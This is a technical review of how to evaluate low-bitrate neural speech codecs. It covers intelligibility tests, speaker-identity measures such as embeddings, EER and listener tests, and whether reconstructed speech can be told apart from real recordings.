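Averaged over speakers and word lists, only two codecs were not significantly worse than the originals: EVS, the conventional telephone codec, at 8 kbps, and a version of DAC retrained on speech, at 1.5 kbps. DAC scored slightly higher than EVS despite its lower bitrate. Leschanowsky and colleagues conclude that neural codecs lose intelligibility below about 1.1 kbps.

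They also report how well the computed scores matched the DRT. For WER, a good match means a strongly negative correlation.

| Metric | Codec averages | Separate speaker genders and word lists |
|---|---|---|
| STOI | 0.958 | 0.595 |
| ESTOI | 0.890 | 0.499 |
| WER | −0.15 | −0.11 |

STOI ranked codecs well but was much worse at explaining finer differences. For example, listeners found the male speakers easier to understand, but STOI scores showed no such difference.

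The correlation of −0.15 for WER seems to contradict Yi and Kim, whose listeners' judgments agreed with WER. It also seems inconsistent with other results in the same study. Over the 13 codec conditions, the published averages for STOI and WER correlate at −0.92. If STOI also correlates with the DRT at 0.958, WER's correlation with the DRT has to be about −0.78 or stronger. The paper's breakdown of listeners' answers by feature, rounded to one decimal place, suggests about −0.9. Codec2 at 0.7 kbps, for instance, had both the highest WER and the lowest intelligibility. The −0.15 must come from a different calculation or contain an error, so it is weak evidence against WER.

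The study gives a good reason not to run a recogniser on isolated words. Whisper got 25% of the female speakers' words and 19% of the male speakers' words wrong even in the original recordings. A DRT listener chooses between two words, but Whisper chooses from its whole vocabulary and has no sentence to narrow the choice. If it writes "tee" for "tea", the word counts as wrong although every sound is right. Yi and Kim used whole sentences, where Whisper's error rate on the originals was under 1%, so errors added by the codec were easy to see. It is therefore better to measure WER on sentences and keep single words for the DRT, even though sentence context lets a recogniser repair some wrong sounds.

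### The IETF test battery and the LRAC challenge

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the Opus standard, is developing a standard set of listening tests for neural extensions to Opus. In the June 2026 draft, Lechler and Wojcicki propose testing the quality of clean speech with MUSHRA-1S, in which listeners rate one codec at a time. Listeners would rate degradation for speech with mild noise or echo and for conversations in which people talk over each other. The DRT would test whether words remain intelligible, using one male and one female recording for each word pair, both clean and in steady noise. Lechler and Wojcicki say it is too early to include computed metrics.

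The draft includes example results, with 95% confidence intervals for the DRT. LACE and NOLACE are neural networks that improve the sound of Opus after decoding. DRED is an Opus extension that sends very compact copies of recent speech in case data gets lost. In these results, it runs as a standalone codec.

| Codec | Bit rate | MUSHRA | DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording | – | 98.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |
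| Opus with NOLACE | 9 kbps | 85.4 | 90.0 ± 2.0 |
| Opus with LACE | 9 kbps | 70.2 | 90.6 ± 1.8 |
| Opus | 9 kbps | 56.2 | 89.0 ± 2.0 |
| Opus | 6 kbps | 24.0 | 86.3 ± 2.4 |
| DRED | 1,772 bps | 60.6 | 90.5 ± 2.2 |
| DRED | 957 bps | 62.3 | 88.1 ± 2.5 |
| DRED | 423 bps | 41.1 | 80.9 ± 3.3 |

NOLACE raised the quality rating of 9 kbps Opus by 29 points but did not make the consonants measurably clearer. The DRT score rose by only 1 point, which is well within the margin of error.

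At 423 bps, DRED sounded better than Opus at 6 kbps, but listeners identified fewer of its words. The DRT scores differ by 5.4 points. Their intervals just overlap, but if the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(3.3² + 2.4²), or 4.1 points, so the loss is probably real. The quality gap may be exaggerated, because Opus at 6 kbps is the usual anchor in MUSHRA-1S, and listeners who hear it in every trial as the bad example may rate it more harshly.

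Cisco used these tests in its 2025 Low-Resource Audio Codec (LRAC) challenge, a contest for codecs that can run on modest hardware. Track 1 was for codecs that reproduce their input, and Track 2 was for codecs that also remove noise and echo. *2025 LRAC Challenge Results* (Cisco, 2025) reports about 186,720 ratings of 17 codecs. In *Low-Resource Audio Codec (LRAC)*, Wojcicki, Isik and colleagues (2025) describe a DRT of 384 items with 15 answers each. For clean speech, they ran it only at 1 kbps because they expected most codecs to score near the maximum at 6 kbps. Cisco barred contestants from tuning their codecs on the published word lists.

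| Codec at 1 kbps, clean speech | MUSHRA | DRT |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1 baseline | 17.9 | 75.9 |
| VoCodec | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| Track 1 winner | 62.7 | 85.4 |
| PhoenixCodec | 60.9 | 85.6 |
| Track 2 baseline | 21.2 | 75.9 |
| VoCodec with noise removal | 58.6 | 76.2 |

In Track 1, quality and intelligibility both improved greatly over the baseline, but the best-sounding codec in the table was not the most intelligible. In Track 2, VoCodec gained 37 points for quality and almost nothing for intelligibility. On noisy speech at 6 kbps, *VoCodec* reports a better quality rating than the baseline (2.89 against 2.25 out of 5) and a slightly lower DRT score (66.4 against 68.2), though the DRT difference is small enough to be chance. The DRT counted for only 10% of the final score in Track 1 and 15% in Track 2, so contestants had more to gain from improving sound quality than from keeping the words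 intelligible.

Cisco's *2025 LRAC Challenge* (2026), a presentation of the findings, reports that codecs trained to remove noise were less intelligible on average than the others, even on clean speech. Noise did the most harm to sustention, the contrast between sustained and abrupt consonants such as "sh" and "ch", whose score fell by 27.3 points. In one example, nearly everyone heard "shoes" as "choose", giving a score of −87, equivalent to 1 right answer and 14 wrong ones. The codec probably removed the start of the "sh" because that sound is itself a kind of noise. The organisers also warn of "clean looking spectrograms but non-intelligible speech", so inspecting the spectrogram may not reveal such errors.

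### Choosing a test

Evaluation should rely more on human listeners at lower bit rates, because a decoder that receives fewer bits is more likely to produce clear but wrong sounds.

| Codec or use | Test for the words |
|---|---|
| Comparing versions during development | WER on sentences with two recognisers, with STOI as a quick check |
| About 6 kbps or more, clean speech | WER on sentences, and listening to every difference |
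| About 1 to 6 kbps | The same, plus a DRT on clean speech |
| Below about 1 kbps | DRT, plus listeners who write down whole sentences |
| Noisy calls, or any codec that removes noise | DRT on both noisy and clean speech |
| Names, numbers or negations matter | Sentences written to test them, with human listeners |

These boundaries are approximate. They rest mainly on Leschanowsky and colleagues' 1.1 kbps threshold and on the LRAC organisers' expectation that clean speech would be fully intelligible at 6 kbps. Intelligibility also varies between codecs at the same bitrate and between recordings. *CleanCodec* (2026) found that codecs with few codes per second lost much more intelligibility on speech unlike their training data, such as expressive speech and other languages, so the test should use the kind of speech the codec will carry.

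Medical dictation, emergency calls and bank orders need the last test in the table because, as *Lost in Transcription* (2026) points out, WER treats all words equally. If the "t" in "can't" is lost, "The patient can't take penicillin" becomes "The patient can take penicillin". This reverses the meaning but raises the WER by only 0.1 percentage points in a test of 1,000 words.

Recognisers are also least reliable on some of these words. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words* (2025) reports that Whisper misses a large share of rare words. If Whisper can't transcribe a surname from the original recording, we can't use its transcript of the reconstruction to tell whether the codec changed the name.

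A better test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word and make sense either way, such as "Take fifteen now" and "Take fifty now", "She can come" and "She can't come", or "Ask for Mr Perry" and "Ask for Mr Berry". Several speakers record both versions of each pair. Listeners hear one reconstruction and choose between the two versions, and their scores are corrected for guessing as in the DRT. Another group should hear the original recordings, since "can" and "can't" are easy to confuse even without a codec. Results for names, numbers and negations should be kept separate, because a good average could hide that a codec regularly turns "fifteen" into "fifty". As in any word check, ruling out rare errors takes hundreds of different recordings.

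## Testing whether the speaker survived

A reconstruction can preserve every word of "Leave the coat by the door" and still sound like a different person. Word tests don't detect this error and quality ratings often miss it, so the voice needs its own test. Software can compare speaker embeddings, and listeners can judge whether two recordings come from the same person, but the two methods sometimes give different results.

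### What identifies a voice

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) divide the cues to a speaker's identity into anatomy and behaviour. The size and shape of the throat, mouth and nose determine the formants, which give a voice its timbre. Anatomy also limits pitch range, and how the vocal folds vibrate affects voice quality, such as breathiness. Behavioural cues include accent, rhythm and habits of pronunciation.

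Listeners need little sound to use some of these cues. Catellier and Voran's *Speaker Identification in Low-Rate Coded Speech* describes a 1963 experiment in which 25 milliseconds of a sustained vowel could be enough to identify a speaker. Removing frequencies above 1,020 Hz, where the higher formants lie, made identification much harder, but removing those below 1,020 Hz did no significant harm.

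Older low-rate coders discarded some of the information that identifies a speaker. The US military's standard coder of the 1980s used linear predictive coding (LPC) at 2,400 bps. Schmidt-Nielsen and Stern explain in *The Effect of LPC Processing on the Recognition of Unfamiliar Speakers* (1985) that the coder filtered out frequencies above 3,600 Hz, sometimes halved or doubled the pitch, and blurred speech sounds by averaging over 22.5-millisecond frames. It preserved rhythm and timing fairly well.

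Neural codecs usually preserve timing too, because each code covers a fixed stretch of the recording. They are more likely to lose fine vocal detail. The 187.5 bps codec that Yi and Kim tested left few bits for timbre, and its decoder had learned only one reader's voice. Codecs trained on many voices can also lose this detail. Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025), in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, note that a quantizer may give similar-sounding frames from different speakers the same codebook entry. The decoder then has less information about whose voice to produce.

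### Speaker embeddings and cosine similarity

ECAPA-TDNN and similar networks learn to tell thousands of speakers apart. The speaker embedding they compute often has 192 numbers, however long the recording is. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with two numbers instead of 192, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

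Many papers report the average similarity between originals and reconstructions, but this number means little on its own. Suppose a codec's average is 0.82. The invented values below show what two embedding networks might give for other pairs of recordings.

| Pair of recordings | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same woman, two different sentences | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Two different women | 0.35 | 0.80 |
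| The codec's reconstruction and another recording of the same woman | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With network 1, the reconstruction is almost as close to the woman's other recordings as her real speech is, but with network 2, it is barely closer to them than a stranger's speech is. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) scored the same synthetic speech with four embedding networks and warns against comparing values from different networks.

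The table compares the reconstruction with a different recording of the woman because the original and its reconstruction share words, intonation and background noise. Any of these could raise the similarity even if the voice were wrong.

Even with one network, listeners can hear differences between codecs that have the same average similarity. Du and colleagues asked at least 30 online listeners to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the speaker in each of 20 reconstructions sounded like the speaker in a natural recording. At 250 bps, three codecs each had an average embedding similarity of 0.92, but listeners rated them 3.11, 3.31 and 3.51. In a second test, at 750 bps, WavTokenizer had by far the lowest similarity, 0.75. Listeners still rated it 3.30, slightly above FlowDec, which had a similarity of 0.87 and a rating of 3.17.

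### Verification trials

Speaker verification tests whether embeddings still separate people after coding. Each trial compares two recordings, either from the same person or from different people. The result is usually an equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The EER is calculated from both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, unlike a raw similarity score.

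EER gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which would suit few banks. Many papers therefore add a detection cost that makes false acceptances more expensive. With the settings that Thakur and colleagues use, it works out as

cost = false rejection rate + 99 × false acceptance rate

and the reported value is the lowest that any threshold gives. Rejecting everyone costs exactly 1, so a value near 1 means that the embeddings are almost useless for that purpose.

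A high EER can also be the desired result. Speech synthesis researchers sometimes test whether software can distinguish a pair of genuine recordings of one speaker from a pair containing one genuine and one synthetic recording of that speaker. As Carbonneau and colleagues explain, if the synthetic voice matches the speaker perfectly, the software can only guess and the EER is 50%. Researchers who report an EER need to specify which pairs they used.

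### Which recordings to compare

Comparing originals with reconstructions shows whether a codec reproduces each voice faithfully. A codec that fails this test can still keep the voices distinct from one another, which can be checked by comparing the reconstructions with each other.

Suppose three women have average pitches of 180, 200 and 220 Hz, and a codec raises every voice by 10%. The reconstructions are at 198, 220 and 242 Hz, so they are still easy to tell apart by pitch. But the first woman's reconstruction has almost the same pitch as the second woman's original, and the second woman's reconstruction has the same pitch as the third woman's original.

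The right comparison depends on the use. If a bank has an uncoded recording of a customer and later receives a call through the codec, it needs to compare uncoded speech with coded speech. If everyone on a conference call goes through the same codec, comparing coded speech with other coded speech shows whether they can tell each other apart. Schmidt-Nielsen and Stern made the same distinction for listeners in 1985, noting that people can learn to recognise someone's telephone voice even when it isn't much like their natural voice.

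### Verification at different bit rates

Thakur and colleagues tested EnCodec, DAC and Opus on VoxCeleb1, a celebrity speech dataset widely used for speaker verification. They appear to have passed both recordings in every trial through the codec, so their results show whether voices stayed distinct. The standard list has 37,611 trials with 40 speakers, and the hard list has 550,894 with 1,251. These are the EERs with ECAPA-TDNN.

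| Codec | Bit rate | Standard list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | – | 0.86% | 1.85% |
| EnCodec | 1.5 kbps | 10.29% | 19.46% |
| EnCodec | 3 kbps | 4.12% | 8.91% |
| EnCodec | 6 kbps | 2.28% | 5.12% |
| EnCodec | 12 kbps | 1.72% | 3.66% |
| EnCodec | 24 kbps | 1.51% | 3.27% |
| DAC | 8 kbps | 1.39% | 3.26% |
| Opus | 6 kbps | 6.38% | 12.04% |
| Opus | 12 kbps | 1.44% | 3.08% |
| Opus | 24 kbps | 1.10% | 2.14% |

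On the standard list, speech compressed with EnCodec at 1.5 kbps had about 12 times the error rate of uncompressed speech. The detection cost rose from 0.10 to 0.80, so a system that must keep out nearly all impostors would do little better with this speech than by rejecting everyone. Results also depend heavily on the choice of trials. The same codec setting and verifier produced nearly twice as many errors on the hard list.

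Opus did much worse than EnCodec at 6 kbps and slightly better at 12 and 24. Thakur and colleagues say Opus does poorly at low rates because it discards everything above 4 kHz. They suggest that neural codecs fall behind at high rates because training rewards pleasant sound over the small details that distinguish speakers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also report results for Opus at 1.5 and 3 kbps, below the 6 kbps minimum in its standard. The EERs at those two rates are nearly identical, 11.75% and 11.61%, so the actual bit rates may not match the labels.

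DAC did slightly better at 8 kbps than EnCodec did at 24 kbps, so bit rate alone doesn't predict how well a codec keeps voices distinct. The exact numbers call for some caution because DAC's EER and detection cost on the hard list are identical to the last digit for two different verifiers, which suggests a copying error. The third verifier gave DAC 3.25%, so the conclusion probably holds.

Of the three verifiers, ERes2Net-Large had the lowest EER on the standard list without a codec (0.57%) but the highest with EnCodec at 3 kbps (5.22%).

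### Words and speakers in African speech

In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant measured word and speaker errors for seven neural codecs on conversations in African-accented English. They also tested speaker verification on recordings of African names and on a multilingual Nigerian dataset. Whisper's word error rate on the uncompressed conversations was 17.3%.

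| Codec | WER, conversations | EER, conversations | EER, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 8 kbps | 29.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 37.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| SemantiCodec, 1.40 kbps | 35.9% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| SemantiCodec, 0.31 kbps | 76.2% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| FocalCodec, 0.65 kbps | 34.9% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| FocalCodec, 0.16 kbps | 57.0% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
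| WavTokenizer S-600, 0.48 kbps | 68.5% | 16.1% | 12.0% |

Every codec added word errors, and the lowest bit rates added the most. But the codecs with the most word errors didn't always have the most speaker errors. At their lowest bit rates, SemantiCodec had more word errors than FocalCodec but only about a third as many speaker errors. At their highest bit rates, the two had similar word error rates, but FocalCodec had far more speaker errors.

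Predicted quality was misleading. The 0.16 kbps version of FocalCodec, which sends 12.5 codes a second, ranked first by UTMOS but last of 31 by speaker EER on both the names and the multilingual recordings. (The total of 31 may be wrong for the names, because the paper's correlations there cover only 26 codec settings, but no other listed codec had a higher EER.) On the conversations, WavTokenizer S-600 ranked first for quality by NISQA but 28th by WER.

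The choice of verifier mattered just as much. Okocha and Grant repeated the conversation test with an older method, which fits a statistical model to mel-cepstral coefficients instead of using a neural network. WavTokenizer S-600 had an EER of 2.4% with the older method and 16.1% with ECAPA-TDNN, while FocalCodec had 14 to 27% with the older method and 4 to 11% with ECAPA-TDNN. An evaluator using only the older method would have wrongly concluded that FocalCodec preserved the speaker's identity less well than WavTokenizer S-600.

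The samples are small. The conversation test used 49 files, and its roughly 2,400 trials are combinations of those files. Several of the EERs are exact multiples of 1/49, or 2.04%, which suggests one same-speaker trial per file, perhaps the original against its own reconstruction. If so, FocalCodec's 10.6% corresponds to errors on about five recordings, and DAC's 0% would be compatible with an underlying false rejection rate of up to 5.9%, at 95% confidence. On the multilingual set, DAC had only 64 trials.

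The WERs are also less certain than they look. In a separate experiment on 49 conversation files, unmodified DAC at 8 kbps had a WER of 21.2%, not 29.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Adapting DAC to about 35 hours of African-accented speech, by training a number of parameters equal to about 1% of the codec's total, lowered the WER to 17.8%, close to the 17.3% for uncompressed speech. At least some of the word errors therefore came from DAC's training rather than its bit rate.

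### Pitch error

Pitch error is simpler than an embedding and easier to interpret. A pitch tracker estimates the fundamental frequency f(t) in each voiced frame of the original and f̂(t) in the reconstruction. The usual summary is the root-mean-square error:

pitch error = √[(1/T) · Σₜ (f(t) − f̂(t))²]

If the original's pitch is 200, 210 and 190 Hz in three frames and the reconstruction's is 200, 220 and 180 Hz, the differences are 0, 10 and 10 Hz and the error is √(200/3), or 8.2 Hz. Squaring the differences gives tracking mistakes a lot of weight. If one frame in ten comes out at 100 Hz instead of 200 and the rest are perfect, the error is 32 Hz, so it helps to check whether the codec or the pitch tracker made the mistake.

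Errors in hertz also make high and low voices hard to compare. A 10 Hz rise is 0.8 semitones for a voice at 200 Hz and 1.7 for one at 100 Hz. The formula 12 · log₂(f̂/f) converts each difference to semitones.

Okocha and Grant found that pitch error and STOI tracked speaker errors about as well as ViSQOL. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the EER, which should be strongly positive for pitch error and strongly negative for the other three metrics.

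| Measure | Conversations | Names | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch error | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| ViSQOL | −0.57 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| STOI | −0.54 | −0.89 | −0.93 |
| UTMOS | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Pitch error also had the strongest correlation with word errors in the conversations, 0.85. Wrong pitch is unlikely to have caused most of those errors in English, but a codec that loses the pitch has probably lost other things as well. The pitch correlations cover fewer codec settings than the others, only eight for the multilingual set. A codec could also reproduce the pitch perfectly while shifting every formant, so a low pitch error can't show that the voice survived.

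### Asking listeners about the voice

In a similarity rating test, like the one by Du and colleagues, listeners hear a natural recording and a reconstruction and rate how alike the speakers sound. The test suits small changes, such as a voice that sounds slightly younger. Using different sentences in the two recordings stops listeners from comparing intonation instead of voice, but it also makes the task harder. The test should include a pair of natural recordings from the same person and a pair from two different people, to show how high and low listeners' ratings go.

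Schmidt-Nielsen (1996) used a same-or-different test in *Characterizing human ability to discriminate talkers over low data rate voice coders*. Listeners heard two different sentences, decided whether one person or two had spoken them, and then rated how dissimilar the voices were. The speakers were ten men and ten women from the Boston area, heard with and without 2,400 bps coders.

Some people say "same" more readily than others, so the share of right answers can mislead. Schmidt-Nielsen used d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell voices apart from that tendency:

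d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Listeners' ability to tell speakers apart can be measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of same-speaker pairs that listeners call the same, F is the share of different-speaker pairs that they wrongly call the same, and z converts a share to its position on a standard normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1), or 2. If coding changes these to 69% and 31%, d′ falls to about 1, and it would be 0 if listeners were guessing.

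Schmidt-Nielsen found that speech coders with higher intelligibility or quality scores did not necessarily make speakers easier to tell apart. Listeners' dissimilarity ratings followed quality more closely than their decisions did. This calls for caution with similarity ratings in general, because listeners may mark down a voice for sounding bad rather than for sounding like someone else.

An ABX test can check whether a codec preserves the speaker's identity. Listeners hear original recordings of two people with similar voices, A and B, and a reconstruction, X, of a different sentence spoken by one of them. They then decide whether the speaker in X is A or B. The test is harder when A and B sound more alike, so every codec should be tested with the same pairs.

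Unfamiliar voices are hard to tell apart even without a codec. Schmidt-Nielsen and Crystal's *Human vs. Machine Speaker Identification with Telephone Speech* reports that panels of listeners had an equal error rate of 8% on three-second telephone samples, the same as the best software in the comparison. In *Speaker discrimination performance for “easy” versus “hard” voices*, Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan found that listeners did better when both recordings were in the same style than when one was read aloud and the other was conversation. If a test compared read originals with conversational reconstructions, the difference in style would cause some of the errors attributed to the codec.

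Listeners who know the speakers can be asked to name the speaker. Colleagues or relatives are the right listeners if the codec is for calls between people who know each other, but they are a poor choice for word tests. *Familiar Voices Are More Intelligible* reports that people understand a familiar voice better when others are talking at the same time, even if the voice has been altered so that they don't recognise it.

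### Speaker tests for military voice coders

NATO tested talker recognisability, as well as intelligibility and quality, when it selected a 1,200 and 2,400 bps speech coder, according to *NATO-NBVC 1200/2400 bps coder selection; results of TNO tests in phase 2*.

Schmidt-Nielsen and Stern recorded people playing the game Battleship over an ordinary channel and the 2,400 bps LPC coder. They formed three groups of five speakers: men with distinctive voices, men with less distinctive voices, and women. Listeners who didn't know the speakers heard each one read a 30-second paragraph, then tried to name the speaker of each of 25 short phrases from the games, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

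In the main experiment, with 72 listeners, the coder made the women and the distinctive men significantly harder to recognise, but it made no significant difference for the less distinctive men. A pilot study had shown the same pattern.

| Speakers in the pilot study | Without coder | With coder |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive men | 47% | 37% |
| Women | 42% | 31% |
| Less distinctive men | 30% | 39% |
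| "Bob", one of the less distinctive men | 35% | 60% |

One of the researchers knew Bob well from work but failed to recognise his voice at a costume party. The coder apparently made his voice more distinctive. But when the researchers swapped one man between the two male groups for a second experiment, Bob lost most of his advantage because listeners often confused him with the newcomer. Recognition scores therefore depend on who else is in the group, so testing a different five speakers can change the result.

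Catellier and Voran gave 25 listeners more help. Each listener chose a name and a portrait for six unfamiliar speakers, practised with feedback, and then identified 360 clips. The clips came in six conditions: undistorted speech, two low-rate speech coders, two combinations of a coder with transmission errors, and heavy noise. With six possible answers, the correction for guessing is

score = (6/5) × (share right − 1/6)

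so 74% right gives a score of 0.69, and 51% gives 0.41. Those were the scores for the best and worst conditions. Over the same conditions, the score for understanding words fell from 0.95 to 0.11. Catellier and Voran conclude that speaker identification was about three times more robust than word intelligibility.

This result doesn't show that neural codecs also preserve voices better than words, because the listeners only had to choose among six people, three of whom had strong accents. However, limited training lowered the listeners' scores. The man who ran the experiment had heard more than 20 hours of the distorted speech, and he identified 98% of the clips, while the others averaged 66%. Two of the male speakers sounded so alike that listeners attributed 34% of one man's clips to the other.

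### How well embeddings match human judgement

Listening tests of speaker identity are slow, and *Automatic evaluation of speaker recognizability of coded speech* (1996) proposed replacing the listeners with speaker recognition software. Recent evidence suggests that the software's verification accuracy is a poor guide to how well it agrees with listeners, so the software with the fewest verification errors may not be the best choice.

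Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, trained embedding networks in 35 ways, combining five model set-ups with seven training objectives. They compared the cosine similarities of the networks' embeddings with listeners' ratings of 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers. A network's EER was almost uncorrelated with its agreement with listeners (rank correlation 0.07).

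The training objective mattered much more. Two versions of ECAPA-TDNN had the same EER, 1.47%, but their similarity scores matched listeners' ratings to different degrees. The correlation was only 0.11 for the version trained to sort recordings into known speakers, and 0.41 for the version trained to place a recording near the average of the same speaker's other recordings.

Chen and colleagues relate this to how many independent directions the embeddings use. Networks that spread speakers over fewer directions matched listeners' judgments better. Restricting one version of ECAPA-TDNN to three numbers instead of 192 raised its correlation with those judgments from 0.08 to 0.74 but made it bad at verification. A network may be able to tell whether two recordings share a speaker without representing how alike two different speakers sound.

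The result has limited relevance to codecs because the ratings compare different people speaking naturally, whereas a codec evaluator compares a person's speech with a slightly altered version of it. Each pair's average rating also came from only about two listeners, so even a perfect network couldn't have reached a correlation of 1. The study is good evidence against choosing a network by EER alone, but weaker evidence about which network would best detect a codec's changes.

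*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with listeners' ratings of Japanese and English speakers and also found only partial agreement. Models trained further for speech recognition agreed less with listeners in their deeper layers, probably because that training suppresses differences between speakers. For a WavLM model trained further for speaker recognition, agreement stayed fairly steady across all layers. An evaluation should therefore name the exact model version and layer it used.

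Embeddings also miss some cues. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict a voice's average pitch and timbre well from its embedding, but not its speaking rate, rhythm or how much its pitch varied. If a codec flattened the woman's lively intonation without changing her average pitch, her embedding might hardly change, but the pitch error would show the difference.

### Noise, tone and clip length

Embeddings can change even when the speaker is the same. Carbonneau and colleagues took two sets of recordings of one person, altered one set, and measured whether software could distinguish them. Because the voice was the same in both, the equal error rate (EER) should have been 50%, which is chance.

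| Difference between the two sets | ECAPA-TDNN | GE2E, an older network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Short clips against long clips | 34% | 34% |
| White noise with 1/100 of the speech energy | 34% | 15% |
| White noise as strong as the speech | 5% | 1% |
| Filter that boosts low frequencies | 38% | 1% |
| The same filter, then corrected to match the original tone | 50% | 50% |

A codec that adds a faint hiss or dulls the sound could therefore score lower on speaker similarity even though every listener still recognises the woman. A codec that removes background noise could also score lower. Using clips of equal length solves the first problem in the table, and matching the average spectrum of the two files solves the last. For noise, an evaluator can add a similar amount to the original, without running it through the codec, and measure how far the noise alone moves the embedding.

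### The speakers behind an average

Suppose a codec is tested on 20 people. Nineteen have a speaker similarity of 0.85, and one has 0.25, about what a stranger would score. The average is still 0.82, which doesn't show that the codec failed to preserve one person's voice. An EER over thousands of trials can miss this failure too, because that person's trials are a small share of the total.

Speakers who are easy to recognise before coding may be hard to recognise after it. One of the women in Catellier and Voran's test was among the easiest speakers to identify in the undistorted recordings and among the hardest in the two worst conditions. Evaluators therefore need results for each speaker, with and without the codec. They can summarise these results by reporting the share of speakers whose reconstructions are closer to someone else's recordings than to their own, along with the results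 for the worst-affected voices, which listeners can then check first.

The number of speakers matters more here than the number of trials. VoxCeleb1's standard list has 37,611 trials but only 40 speakers. Even if a codec preserved all 40 voices, it could fail for up to 7% of speakers in the population they represent, at 95% confidence.

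## Measuring whether reconstructed speech can be told from a recording

A codec can keep the words and the voice and still leave traces that distinguish its output from a recording. Quality ratings measure how good speech sounds, while detection tests whether any cue, audible or not, separates a set of reconstructions from a set of recordings. Unusually clean speech can reveal a codec as easily as a buzz can, and FocalCodec's output at 0.16 kbps scored higher on UTMOS than the original recordings did.

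### Good speech that is detectable, and poor speech that is genuine

If an evaluator passes 44.1 kHz recordings through the 24 kHz EnCodec, the output loses everything above 12 kHz. Few listeners would mind, but a program that measures the energy above 12 kHz could perfectly separate the recordings from the reconstructions. To find out whether the codec leaves subtler traces, the evaluator has to compare both sets at 24 kHz.

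In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which people judged whether clips were real or fake. Players recognised only 61.3% of the clips from commercial speech generators as fake, while a software detector was right more than 90% of the time.

A detector may also mistake a poor-quality genuine recording for a fake. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) tested a detector on real speech from people of many ages and backgrounds. The detector made few mistakes, but the recordings it wrongly flagged had much lower speech quality than the rest. Its error rate generally fell as clips got longer and cleaner.

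Rating speech and detecting fakes are also different tasks for listeners. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) points out that people who rate synthetic speech usually know that a machine produced it, and they grade it. In a detection test, listeners don't know whether a machine produced the clip, and they must choose between two answers. They may call a clip fake even though it sounds very natural.

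### Running a real-or-synthetic test

In a real-or-synthetic test, listeners hear one clip at a time and say whether it is a recording or synthetic. In an ABX test, they hear two different clips, A and B, and say which one matches a third clip, X. If A says "coat" and B says "goat", listeners can easily match X to the right clip, but they can't tell from the words which clip is the recording.

1. Choose originals and reconstructions from many speakers, and make sure that no listener hears both versions of a sentence. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, gave each listener 20 real voices and artificial copies of 20 other speakers.
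2. Match the sampling rate, loudness and silences of the two sets, so that listeners can't sort the clips by volume or length.
3. Use equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, without telling listeners the proportion.
4. Play a few labelled examples first, but give no feedback during the test unless the aim is to measure trained listeners.
5. Include trapping questions, as in an online quality test, and exclude listeners who get them wrong.

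Feedback makes a modest difference. Müller and Choong's game showed players the right answer after every clip. Players got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, compared with 71.0% for those who had played more than 15. Some of that gain may come from better players staying longer, since most people had stopped by round 50.

To score the test, call a synthetic clip that the listener labels synthetic a hit, and a recording that the listener labels synthetic a false alarm. If a listener has 70% hits and 40% false alarms on equal numbers of clips, they are right about 70% of the synthetic clips and 60% of the recordings, so their accuracy is 65%. The same formula as in the speaker tests gives d′:

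d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78

As in the speaker tests, accuracy alone can mislead. These three invented listeners are equally good at hearing the difference, but some are more suspicious than others:

| Listener | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30.0% | 9.6% | 60% | 0.78 |
| In between | 70.0% | 40.0% | 65% | 0.78 |
| Suspicious | 95.0% | 80.7% | 57% | 0.78 |

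If a listener gets every clip of one kind right, z is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of answers before computing the shares.

A test also needs enough answers to detect a small difference. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for n answers is roughly 1/√n, so 100 answers give a margin of 10 percentage points and 2,500 give a margin of 2. Answers from the same person or about the same clip tend to be alike, which makes the true margin wider.

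### What listeners can tell

Most of the recent listener studies use voice clones, which are synthetic voices that imitate a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. They asked 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. On average, listeners correctly labeled 67.4% of the recordings and 60.8% of the clones.

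Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were synthetic. The typical listener said "same person" 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the other speaker, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The clones therefore preserved the speaker's identity well, but listeners could still identify them as synthetic more often than chance.

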